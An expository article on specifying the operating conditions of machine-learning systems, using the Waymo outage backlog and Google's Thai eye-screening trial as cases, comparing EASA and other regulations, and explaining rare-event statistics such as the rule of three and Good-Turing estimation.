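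Waymo's designers had planned for dark traffic signals. Its cars treat a junction with a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and occasionally ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But the outage also caused a spike in requests for confirmation, which created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion in some places. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

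A simple model of a queue shows how a procedure that works at one junction can fail across a city. Suppose that cars reach dark signals N times an hour, that they ask for confirmation in a share q of those cases, and that the staff can answer c requests an hour. If Nq is greater than c, the number of unanswered requests after t hours is

backlog = (Nq − c) × t

In an invented example, N is 1,000, q is 10% and c is 60. The staff receive 100 requests an hour and answer 60, so after one hour 40 cars are waiting, and the last will wait another 40 minutes. On a normal day, with perhaps ten encounters an hour, the staff would receive one request an hour and answer it immediately.

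The model leaves out how waiting cars affect other traffic. A commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats each car as independent.

The design seems not to have accounted for how signal failures are linked. If 1,000 signals each had a one-in-1,000 chance of being dark, independently of one another, a planner would expect about one dark signal at a time and almost never hundreds. But signals share a power supply, so they can all fail together, and a planner can't predict this from how often a single signal fails. A description of a single car's operating conditions would not reveal the problem either, because the number of other cars requesting help is a condition of the whole fleet.

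The 7,000 crossings are evidence against the alternative explanation that the cars could not handle dark signals at all, although the figure comes from Waymo and does not show how many attempts failed. A photo caption in Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) supports that explanation, describing a car as unable to detect the traffic lights. The cars were also far from the only cause of the traffic jams. Police officers had to direct traffic by hand, and the city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home.

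Alternatively, Waymo may have had too few remote staff or an outdated procedure. IoT Insider reports that the company acknowledged limitations in processes it had designed during its early deployment. More staff would have shortened the queue, but someone would first have had to plan for a citywide outage, so this explanation is hard to separate from the missing relation. Waymo's remedy also suggests that the description was incomplete. According to Smart Cities Dive, the company is updating its fleet to give the cars more information about regional power outages, which in effect adds a parameter to the description. The omission probably explains most of the backlog, but it is unclear how much of the congestion it explains.

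### Poor light in the examination room: Thailand, 2020

The medical case is Google's trial of an eye-screening model in Thai clinics, which its researchers described in 2020. The model checked photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a diabetes complication that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 1,500 ophthalmologists for 4.5 million patients with diabetes. Nurses usually emailed batches of normal-looking images to a specialist and waited one to two weeks for the results.

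The model had done well on images from the national screening programme. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared it with the programme's own graders on 25,326 images. The model detected 97% of the cases that needed a referral, while the graders detected 74%. It correctly identified 96% of the images that needed no referral, slightly fewer than the graders' 98%.

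These figures apply only to images that were good enough to grade. The researchers had excluded 4,595 of 29,943 images (15%) because the human grader, the model or both classed them as ungradable, and they warned that this may have inflated the model's performance. The exclusion limited the operating conditions that the study covered, and the study could not show how often images from a busy clinic would fall outside them.

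*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes nurses' use of the model in 11 clinics. According to MIT Technology Review's account of the trial, nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images. In the earlier study, the model rejected at most 15% of images, a share that also includes those rejected only by the human graders.

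The share of patients affected may have been higher than a fifth. If a nurse takes one photograph of each eye and the model rejects a fifth of all photographs, the share of patients with a rejected image is at least 20%, when both photographs always fail together, and rises to 36% if they fail independently. Both photographs are taken in the same room, so the true figure was probably between the two. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or could not take time off work.

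Google's developers knew that some photographs would be poor and designed the model to reject them. Their main mistake was apparently that they lacked a realistic estimate of how often this would happen. Room lighting may also have been a missing parameter, since a collection of photographs does not necessarily include a record of the rooms where nurses took them. The system did at least detect that it was outside its limits, so the result was a wasted journey instead of a confident wrong answer.

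The model may have been too strict. Some nurses thought so, particularly when it rejected a scan that seemed to show no sign of disease, but the evidence is mixed. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues asked specialists to review a sample of images on which the model and the human graders disagreed about quality. The specialists agreed with the model 70.9% of the time and with the graders 29.0% of the time. A looser threshold would therefore have accepted some unusable images, but it would also have saved some patients a journey.

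The rule for handling rejected images mattered at least as much. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the researchers changed the protocol during the study. Eye specialists reviewed each ungradable image alongside the patient's medical records, and the patient was no longer referred automatically. This reduced unnecessary travel without changing the model or the lighting. Slow internet connections caused further delays because the images had to be uploaded for analysis. One nurse said her clinic had been able to screen only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning. Connection speed was an operating condition of the whole service that tests of the model on stored images would not have covered.

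The model remained accurate when it gave an answer. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in the Thai programme between December 2018 and March 2020, found an accuracy of 94.7% for vision-threatening disease. Regional specialists checked every image as a precaution. The incomplete description therefore explains much of the high rejection rate, but the referral rule caused most of the inconvenience to patients.

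## What the rules require to be complete

Regulators have begun to require developers to look for omissions like these before a system enters service. Their rules differ in whether the description, the data or the tests must be complete, and in whether a developer has to reach a fixed figure or may argue that the work is sufficient. Some of the most detailed demands come from EASA, which published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024.

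### EASA's objectives

The paper sets numbered objectives for the applicant, meaning the company that seeks approval, and suggests ways to meet most of them. EASA starts from the description: "A correct and complete definition of the ODD is a prerequisite" for data of adequate quality. Six objectives turn this principle into tasks. ("AI/ML constituent" is EASA's term for the machine-learning part of a system.)

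| Objective | What the applicant should do | What EASA leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| DA-03 | Define "the set of parameters pertaining to the AI/ML constituent ODD" | When the list is long enough |
| DA-04 | Write data requirements, including "the completeness and representativeness of the data sets" | The level of either |
| DA-07 | Validate the requirements, with an expert review of parameters, ranges and interdependencies | What counts as passing the review |
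| DM-07 | Verify the data against the requirements | The method and the pass mark |
| DM-08 | Confirm "the appropriateness of the defined ODD" and that the test data cover it "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness" | Which level is necessary |
| LM-16 | Confirm that verification is complete, including "a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters" | How finely to divide each parameter, and how many tests each pair needs |

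For DA-03, EASA suggests designers could stop refining the ODD once the model meets certain performance requirements. Designers measure performance on data they collected according to the ODD, so good performance can show that the ranges are not too wide for the model, but not that the list of parameters is long enough.

For data completeness (DM-07), EASA relies on MLEAP, an EU-funded research project on how to approve machine-learning applications. The project found that developers must assess completeness case by case with several methods, and that most cases need extensive expert work and judgement. EASA lists some candidate methods, such as counting the data points in each cell of the ODD, but doesn't specify how many points a cell should contain.

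For representativeness, EASA names standard statistical tests that compare the frequencies in the data with the expected ones. It gives no significance level, but it wants applicants to set their requirements before they choose a test, which makes it harder to try several tests and report only one that the data pass.

A test set can pass the checks on frequencies and on pairs and still contain almost no examples of a dangerous combination. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* checks representativeness one parameter at a time and treats the coverage of pairs as a separate task. Suppose the camera's test set has 70,000 images, of which 7,000 show a low sun and 10,000 a wet runway. These shares match the assumed frequencies of one in ten and one in seven. If a single image shows both conditions, the pair also counts as covered, although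 one image gives almost no information about the failure rate in glare.

LM-16 comes closest to a fixed standard, because "all pairs" suggests 100%, but EASA does not prescribe how many ranges each parameter should be divided into. The camera's six parameters form 15 pairs (6 × 5 / 2). With three ranges per parameter, the tests have to reach 135 combinations (15 × 3 × 3), and with ten they have to reach 1,500 (15 × 10 × 10). The designers could report full coverage in either case.

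Objective LM-04 does require a number, a generalisation bound, but again EASA does not set its value. The bound limits the gap G between a model's error rate on its training data and its error rate on new inputs. One classical version, which holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, is

G < √[(d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of training examples and d, the VC dimension, measures how complex a pattern the type of model can fit. Take a fairly simple model with d = 10,000, a million training images and δ = 5%. G is then below 0.23, so a model that makes no errors in training could still be wrong on up to 23% of new images. Reducing this to 1% would take about 1.2 billion images. EASA concedes that for large models such bounds are often too loose to help without an unreasonable amount of data. The bound also does not cover conditions that the description left out.

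When a function approved for one airport moves to another, the paper says EASA expects the boundaries of the ODD to vary but expects no new parameters. EASA also does not expect the applicant to repeat the validation under DA-07, which includes the expert review. The applicant could therefore miss a parameter that matters much more at the new airport. If the camera's first runway lies north to south and the second east to west, for example, the sun's direction matters little at the first airport but a great deal at the second, so the designers need to add it as a parameter. DM-08 still applies and includes a reassessment of the ODD, which gives the applicant another chance to find the omission.

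### The proposed rules of November 2025

The concept paper is guidance, and EASA is now drafting regulation on the same subject. On 10 November 2025 it published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, as a draft for public comment. EASA describes the draft as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The consultation ran for three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

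The draft still links the description of operating conditions to the data. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that organisations will have to define the operational domain of each AI system and ensure that the training, validation and test data "accurately represent the conditions" of its use. The draft also keeps the requirements for traceable data and independent data sets, and the ban on systems that continue to learn in operation. It mainly changes the rules' legal form and reach. It sets up one framework for all of aviation, independent of any particular technology, and initially limits how critical a function an AI system may perform.

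EASA's explanation gives no figure for coverage. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) claims that neither NPA 2025-07 nor ED-324, the aviation industry's planned standard for machine learning, sets a criterion for "structural completeness". The claim concerns the documents that govern an AI system, a wider category than ODDs. Even if it is correct, NPA 2025-07 and ED-324 could still set requirements for data or tests like those in the concept paper.

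The rules were still at the proposal stage in September 2026. EASA had announced a second notice for that year to connect the general framework to existing aviation regulations. Its September paper to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities lists the first notice among the agency's recent work, but not a second (EASA, 2026). Without a connection to existing regulations, manufacturers cannot yet use the framework to determine how the new specifications fit into aircraft certification, for example.

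EASA has proposed a third issue of the concept paper and took comments on it until 12 August 2026. This issue extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Completeness matters more for such systems because a pilot may not be present to recognise a condition the designers forgot.

### Rules for other sectors

Besides ISO 34503, the road-vehicle standard for ODDs, three sets of rules cover some of the same topics. The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI, and UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating autonomous vehicles. The United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations writes driving rules that many countries apply. The table compares them with the concept paper.

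| Rule | Description | Data | Tests | Is a reasoned argument enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Correct and complete, after expert review | Complete and representative | All pairs of parameters | Largely, since the applicant sets the levels |
| AI Act, Article 10 | No separate requirement | Complete "to the best extent possible" | Test data only | Yes, with documentation |
| ISO 34503 | Common headings and format | None | None | Not addressed |
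| UL 4600 | Argued in the safety case | Argued in the safety case | Argued in the safety case | Yes, with evidence |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Declared by the manufacturer | None | Fixed criteria for some scenarios | Only in part |
| New UN rules for automated driving | Defined by the manufacturer | Through the safety case | Safety case plus track and road tests | Yes, with tests and an audit |

Article 10 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's 2021 proposal required their data to be complete, without qualification. The final 2024 text added "to the best extent possible" and tied completeness to the system's intended purpose. Developers must also identify gaps in their data and take account of the setting where people will use the system. The second duty is relevant to cases like Google's eye-screening model in the poorly lit Thai clinics.

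These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), an amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

The Act does not apply Article 10 directly to aircraft and cars, but it requires EU authorities to take its high-risk requirements into account when they write rules for those sectors. NPA 2025-07 is part of that process. For example, Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* links EASA's objective on unfair bias to Article 10's provisions on bias.

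ISO 34503 helps with describing operating conditions, but it does not cover test procedures or monitoring. It sorts driving conditions under three main headings: scenery, such as roads and junctions; environmental conditions, such as weather and light; and dynamic elements, such as other traffic. Shared headings make some omissions easier to see. Uber's written limits for its test cars in Tempe left out lighting, which a writer working through the standard would have had to consider. The headings would have been less likely to reveal the missing relation between pedestrians and places without a crosswalk.

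UL 4600, by contrast, covers almost everything but sets few fixed figures. The developer writes a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The standard lists many topics and common pitfalls that the argument has to address, and an independent assessor reviews the result. Developers must also choose indicators that show in operation whether a claim still holds. If the runway camera had a safety case, one claim might be that glare occurs on fewer than one approach in 1,000. Its designers would then count the approaches with glare in service and revise the case if it occurred more often.

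UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane on motorways, shows what a fixed criterion looks like. In its original version from 2021, the car must avoid a collision with a slower vehicle that cuts in visibly ahead of it, if the time to collision at that moment is more than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. At a difference of 10 m/s (36 km/h), the threshold is about 1.2 seconds. Regulators could set this number because they had already named the scenario. A criterion of this kind gives no protection in scenarios that nobody named.

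The UN's newer rules cover automated driving systems in general, and negotiators aimed to adopt them in June 2026. A fixed list of tests could not cover every road and every kind of vehicle, so the rules rely on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and reports from vehicles in service.

### A fixed metric or a reasoned argument

If the rules don't fix a metric, an applicant can choose the standard the authority will judge it by. Two companies with the same camera could both report covering all pairs, one after reaching 135 combinations and the other after reaching 1,500. The authority would have to notice the difference and persuade the first company to do more, with no rule that requires it. EASA's warning about choosing a statistical test after the fact suggests that it takes this risk seriously.

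Aviation also has a precedent for fixed metrics. DO-178C, the standard for conventional aircraft software, requires tests to reach every statement in the code of moderately critical programs, and sets stricter criteria for the most critical ones. Engineers derive these tests from the requirements, so if no test reaches a piece of code, a requirement may be missing.

This works because the code exists separately from the requirements, so engineers can compare the two. An ODD has nothing similar to compare it against, so engineers cannot use a coverage figure to find a missing parameter in the same way.

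A coverage target might even discourage thorough descriptions. With three ranges per parameter, the camera's six parameters produce 135 pairwise combinations. Adding the sun's direction as a seventh parameter raises the number to 189, and leaving out one of the original six lowers it to 90. A company under pressure to reach 100% would save work by listing fewer parameters. This is probably the best reason not to judge an ODD by coverage alone, and it would hold even if regulators could agree on a percentage.

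A reasoned argument avoids that incentive, because an assessor can ask why the sun's direction is missing. But the result depends on how much the assessor knows, and standards for such arguments may offer too little help. TNO (2025), a Dutch research institute, considers UL 4600 and ISO 21448 (a standard for hazards that arise without a system fault) insufficient for AI that learns from data. TNO makes this criticism in a flyer for its own work on the problem, so it has an interest in finding a gap.

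Regulators could also prescribe what developers must compare their data with, without setting a percentage. The University of Warwick's OASISS framework checks driving data against both the ODD and the conditions a vehicle is likely to meet. If a car's ODD excludes snow but the car will drive in London, where it occasionally snows, the framework checks whether the data include snow anyway. Local weather records can serve as the reference, as code does in DO-178C, because they exist whether or not the designers thought of snow. Weather records would not help with conditions that nobody records, such as glare on a wet runway.

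EASA expects applicants to draw on industry standards for the parameters themselves. If every maker of runway cameras used the same list and ranges, coverage figures would be comparable, and no company could improve its score by dropping a parameter. But a condition missing from the shared list would also be missing from every manufacturer's data and tests.

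## Rare events and how to estimate what has not been seen

A shared list of conditions is most likely to omit the rare ones, because its writers have rarely or never seen them. Engineers have several terms for unusual conditions, but their official definitions can miss combinations like the glare on the runway.

### Edge cases, corner cases and rare combinations

EASA defines an edge case as a situation that is rare on one parameter of the ODD, and a corner case as one that is rare on each of two or more parameters. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) uses the same terms for extreme values, whether or not they are rare. By that definition, rain of exactly 5 mm per hour is an edge case for the runway camera even at an airport where it rains that hard every afternoon.

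The table compares the two sets of categories. Its examples come from Kaakai and colleagues' take-off model, whose ODD covers Mach 0 to 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and 0 to 15,000 feet.

| Category | EASA | Kaakai and colleagues | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge case | Rare value of one parameter | One parameter at its minimum or maximum | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet |
| Corner case | Rare values of two or more parameters | A vertex of the ODD | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet |
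| Infeasible corner case | Outside the intended function | The same | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where no runway exists |
| Outlier | Outside the range of at least one parameter | Outside the ODD | A heavy cargo aircraft that takes off faster than Mach 0.4 |
| Inlier | Faulty data that appear to lie inside the ODD | The same | 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000 |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD only because it lacks a parameter | The same | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air |

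Everything else inside the ODD is nominal, or ordinary. EASA's definition makes a low sun over a wet runway nominal because neither value is rare. The sun is below 10 degrees on one approach in ten, and the runway is wet on one in seven. Kaakai and colleagues' definitions are only slightly more helpful. A sun at 5 degrees is inside the range of 0 to 60, so it is not an extreme. "Wet" might count as an extreme because it is the last surface on the list, but then every wet landing would be an edge case, with or without glare.

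A better name for it is a rare combination, which consists of values that are each common but seldom occur together. One way to look for such pairs is to compare how often two values coincide with how often they would coincide if they were independent:

r = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

Suppose one approach in 1,000 has both a low sun and a wet runway. Then r is 0.001 / (1/10 × 1/7) = 0.07, so the pair occurs at 7% of the rate expected if the two were independent.

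Driving has many combinations of this kind. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), compares a pedestrian who rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign with a construction worker who holds a stop sign on a pole. Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs. But a car should drive on after stopping at the fixed sign, and wait at the worker's sign until the worker turns it to "slow".

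Koopman defines an edge case as anything that the training data under-represent, whether or not it is rare in the world. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) gives a similar formal definition, under which a data point stops being a corner case once it is added to the training set. This definition helps developers decide what data to collect next. Taken literally, however, it would no longer count a scene with glare as a corner case after one image of it was added, and one image is unlikely to improve the system's perception in glare much.

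A condition that is rare by any of these definitions is not necessarily dangerous. A freshly painted runway is rare, but the paint makes it easier to see on camera. Pedestrians away from crossings were common on Uber's test route in Tempe, yet its software was not designed to handle them. A search for rare conditions will therefore find many harmless ones and miss some that are common and unsafe.

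### Triggering conditions and the four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, starts from danger instead of rarity. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from an inadequate design, even when every part works as designed. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that the standard covers insufficiencies in both specification and performance. A triggering condition turns such an insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. For the runway camera, the missing sun direction is an insufficiency in the specification, and the network's inability to find the markings in glare is an insufficiency in performance. Low sun ahead over a wet runway is the triggering condition.

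The standard sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The designers know that glare hides the runway and have not yet dealt with it | A dry runway at midday |
| **Unknown** | Rubber covers the markings, and nobody has noticed that the camera then fails | Fresh paint, which nobody considered and which causes no trouble |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas, the known and the unknown. They can make a known hazardous scenario safe by improving the system, or keep the system out of it by restricting the ODD. They have to discover an unknown one before they can do either. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE*, developers following the standard start with the specification, then search for triggering conditions, test the known hazardous scenarios, explore for unknown ones and estimate the remaining risk. The search continues after the vehicle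 enters service.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) stresses that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it. That number can be a misleading guide to risk. A thousand unknown scenarios that each cause an accident once in a billion trips together cause one accident per million trips. A single unknown scenario that causes an accident once in 10,000 trips causes a hundred times as many.

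The standard also asks developers to account for the dependence between scenarios and triggering conditions. Suppose that heavy rain and poor visibility each occur on one approach in 50. If they were independent, both would occur on one approach in 2,500. If half of the approaches in heavy rain also have poor visibility, the true figure is one in 100, 25 times as high. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) sorts triggering conditions into five groups: the environment, infrastructure, interference with communications, other road users and the vehicle's own behaviour. It describes the dependencies between them as an open challenge, partly because getting the numbers from weather records and road-maintenance reports would need a new kind of analysis.

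Some triggering conditions can be found by looking for an excess of errors. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) applies statistical tests to data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. At a significance level of 5%, the test should flag about 50 scenes in 1,000 by chance alone. If it flags 120, something in those scenes is probably causing errors, and experts can look for it.

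The standard relies on statistics-based testing for the unknown hazardous scenarios. It calls for the likelihood of encountering one to be "sufficiently small" but doesn't set a figure. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 methods that the standard suggests for estimating the remaining risk. The simplest way to gather evidence is to operate the system for a long time and see whether anything goes wrong.

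### How long a failure-free test must last

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that remains plausible, set this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For a small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of n successes in a row would be less than 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The runway camera would need three million approaches without a failure to support a claim of one failure per million approaches.

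Rare combinations make the test even longer. To show that the camera fails on fewer than 1% of approaches with glare, its designers need 300 such approaches without a failure. If one approach in 1,000 has glare, they have to record about 300,000 approaches. They can simulate glare as often as they like, but only if someone has thought to include it.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this calculation to driverless cars. Human driving in the United States resulted in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) estimated that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to drive that far.

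Waymo has now driven about that far. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 271.3 million driverless miles in five US cities up to the end of June 2026, with about 50 million more each quarter. At that pace, the company would have passed 275 million in early July.

However, Waymo's record includes at least one death. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The US death rate includes crashes regardless of fault, so a fair comparison should include this one. After one event in n trials, the 95% upper bound rises from 3/n to about 4.74/n, and the required distance rises to 435 million miles. If this were the only death so far and no others followed, Waymo would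 reach that distance in the spring of 2027.

Estimating the rate of less severe outcomes takes far fewer miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. Even the upper bound for three events, 7.75/n, gives 2.9 such crashes per 100 million miles, against about 21 for human drivers. The sample is therefore easily large enough to show that Waymo's rate is lower, provided that Waymo has estimated the human rate correctly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, independently found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million miles, although Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

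All of these bounds assume that neither the system nor its use changes. Jones (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) quotes a mailing-list discussion in which the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini makes this point. Strictly applied, the assumption means that the count restarts with every software update or new city. Restarting is excessive if an update changes little, but nobody can tell from the mileage alone how much of the old evidence still applies.

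The quality of the records matters too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers an alarm for unsafe driving conditions whose log records failures without distinguishing missed dangers from false alarms. The paper shows that assessors can make overly optimistic claims from such coarse data even when they try to use it conservatively.

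Mileage also provides little information about conditions in which the system has not driven. Waymo's five cities are Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco area, so 271 million miles there would be weak evidence about driving in a Minneapolis winter.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Even within one city, a fleet will keep meeting combinations of conditions that it has never recorded. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate how often this will happen, developing an idea of Alan Turing's. Biologists use the method for undiscovered species, and linguists use it for words that have not yet appeared in a text.

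For a fleet of cars, engineers would assign every trip to a type, such as one combination of parameter ranges. After n trips, they count the types that have appeared exactly once, called singletons. If there are f₁ of them, then

P(next trip is of an unseen type) ≈ f₁ / n

To see why, we can compare each recorded trip with all the others. Of the n trips, f₁ are singletons, so a fraction f₁/n are of a type that appears in none of the others. The next trip can similarly be compared with all the recorded ones, so the chance that its type is new is about f₁/n.

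The algebra shows how good the approximation is. If type i has probability pᵢ, then on average

f₁/n = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

unseen probability = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The exponents differ by one, so the estimate is too high on average, by at most 1/n. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) discusses this bias, which is negligible for large samples.

Suppose that a company records 100,000 trips and finds 60 singletons, which are combinations of conditions that occur only once. The chance that the next trip has an unseen combination is then about 60 / 100,000, or 0.06%. At a million trips a day, the fleet would encounter combinations absent from the original records about 600 times a day, though some of these combinations would be repeats. Waymo makes more than 500,000 paid trips a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos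 accidentes* (2026). At the same hypothetical rate of 0.06%, it would have about 43 such encounters a day.

The types that appeared exactly twice provide further information. Suppose there are 20 of them (f₂ = 20). A standard approximation puts the error of the estimate at √(f₁ + 2f₂) / n = 0.01%, so the true figure probably lies between 0.04% and 0.08%, or 400 to 800 encounters a day. Another formula, due to the statistician Anne Chao, gives a lower estimate for the number of unseen types:

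f₁² / (2f₂) = 60² / 40 = 90

So at least 90 combinations are probably still missing, and if there are exactly 90, each occurs on average about once in 150,000 trips.

A real trip may pass through many combinations, for instance when a shower begins halfway. *STADS* (2018), which applies the same statistics to software testing, includes a version for inputs that belong to several types at once. Applied to trips, f₁/n estimates the average number of new combinations per trip.

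### What the estimate assumes

Good-Turing estimation requires independent observations, and trips are not independent. During a single snowstorm, 500 trips may record the same combination of snow and darkness. The combination then counts as seen 500 times, although the fleet has experienced only one such storm. This hides singletons, the combinations observed only once, and makes the estimated probability of meeting an unseen combination too low. Counting days or storms instead of trips is more cautious, and gives a much smaller sample and usually a higher estimate.

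The conditions must also stay stable. Records from May to September provide little information about January, and a new city can have combinations that were impossible in the old one.

The choice of ranges affects the result even more. If engineers divide the parameters so finely that every trip is unique, all the trips are singletons and the estimate is 100%, whereas it is zero if they put all the trips into one type. As with the coverage of pairs, a figure of 0.06% therefore cannot be interpreted without the ranges used to calculate it.

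*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea from types that have never appeared to types that have appeared fewer than τ times, and calls the total probability of those types the blind-spot mass. One of its data sets comes from motion sensors worn by people doing everyday activities. Dividing the data by activity alone gives 14 types. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement raises the number to 78, and the blind-spot mass also rises.

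When a second set of sensor data is divided much more finely, 95% of the probability lies in types with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues find the same 95% for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and conclude that the problem is general. That seems too strong, because with so few admissions and so many possible diagnoses, most types will have only a handful of examples in any hospital. The reported results also use observed frequencies instead of the Good-Turing estimate, so they give types that never appeared a probability of zero. The paper shows the effect of finer ranges well, but it does not test how accurately Good-Turing predicts what will turn up next.

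Published applications to driving data seem to be scarce. A company with a large fleet could easily run a convincing test by making the estimate from one month's trips and then counting the new combinations in the next month. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) notes that the estimator works best for rare items, so users must choose a threshold above which to switch to ordinary frequencies. This limitation matters more for estimating each type's probability than for estimating the total probability of unseen types. The paper proposes an alternative based on maximum likelihood.

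The main limit of Good-Turing estimation, even with perfect data, is that it covers only unseen combinations of recorded parameters and cannot reveal a parameter that is missing from the records. For example, if the sun's position was not recorded, the camera's landings into the sun add nothing to the count of singletons, so the estimate could be close to zero even though the camera fails on all of them.

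EASA's category of novelty covers such cases. In Kaakai and colleagues' example, the take-off model takes speed and altitude as inputs but not air temperature, so in warm air it responds as if the aircraft were flying at a different speed. They warn that monitors may be unable to detect novelty in operation, because any feature a monitor could detect would already be a parameter. Sometimes the model's output falls outside its permitted range, which reveals the problem. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) calls this kind of ignorance ontological uncertainty, because the model lacks something that exists in the world, and argues that a safety case for an autonomous system must address it separately.

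### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Companies can partly avoid this limit by counting near misses and unexpected failures instead of recorded conditions. After each one, an engineer works out the cause and assigns it to a category, which need not match any existing parameter. The company then fixes the problem and continues driving. Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that this cycle may bring little improvement.

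In a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two fleets that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles and drive a billion miles in testing. In one case there are 100 possible kinds of surprise, and in the other there are 100,000. If surprises of one kind occur every m miles on average, the share of kinds that have not appeared after T miles is e^(−T/m). This gives the following results:

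| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises in a billion miles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds that appear at least once | almost all | 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing those kinds | about 22 billion | 1.01 million |

With 100,000 kinds of rare event, fixing a thousand of them improves safety by 1%. The distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that each rare event is very unlikely but there are so many that together they dominate the risk. The fleet would need to drive about 1.2 trillion miles to see every kind once, roughly 40% of the distance that Americans drive in a year. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) observe in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* that in the real world a tester can always find another type of scenario.

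The Good-Turing estimate can help tell the two fleets apart long before the billion miles are over. After 100 million miles, each has had about 100 surprises. With 100 possible kinds, about 37 of these surprises would be the only one of their kind so far, so the estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is about 37%. With 100,000 kinds, nearly all 100 would be the only one of their kind, and the estimated chance is close to 100%. The company has to keep recording each condition after fixing it, because otherwise successful fixes would prevent repeats and make every surprise look unique. Engineers also have to agree on which surprises are of the same kind, which may be the hardest part.

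Koopman's numbers are illustrative, and his 2018 slides put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The strongest evidence against a pessimistic reading is probably Waymo's low rate of serious crashes. A car can brake for a strange object without recognising it, so one general response can make many kinds of surprise harmless. But the crash rate measures average risk, while Koopman's argument is about how quickly fixes can reduce the remaining risk. A fleet can be safer than human drivers and still improve very slowly. According to Infobae, Koopman also objects that overall safety figures can give too little weight to edge cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

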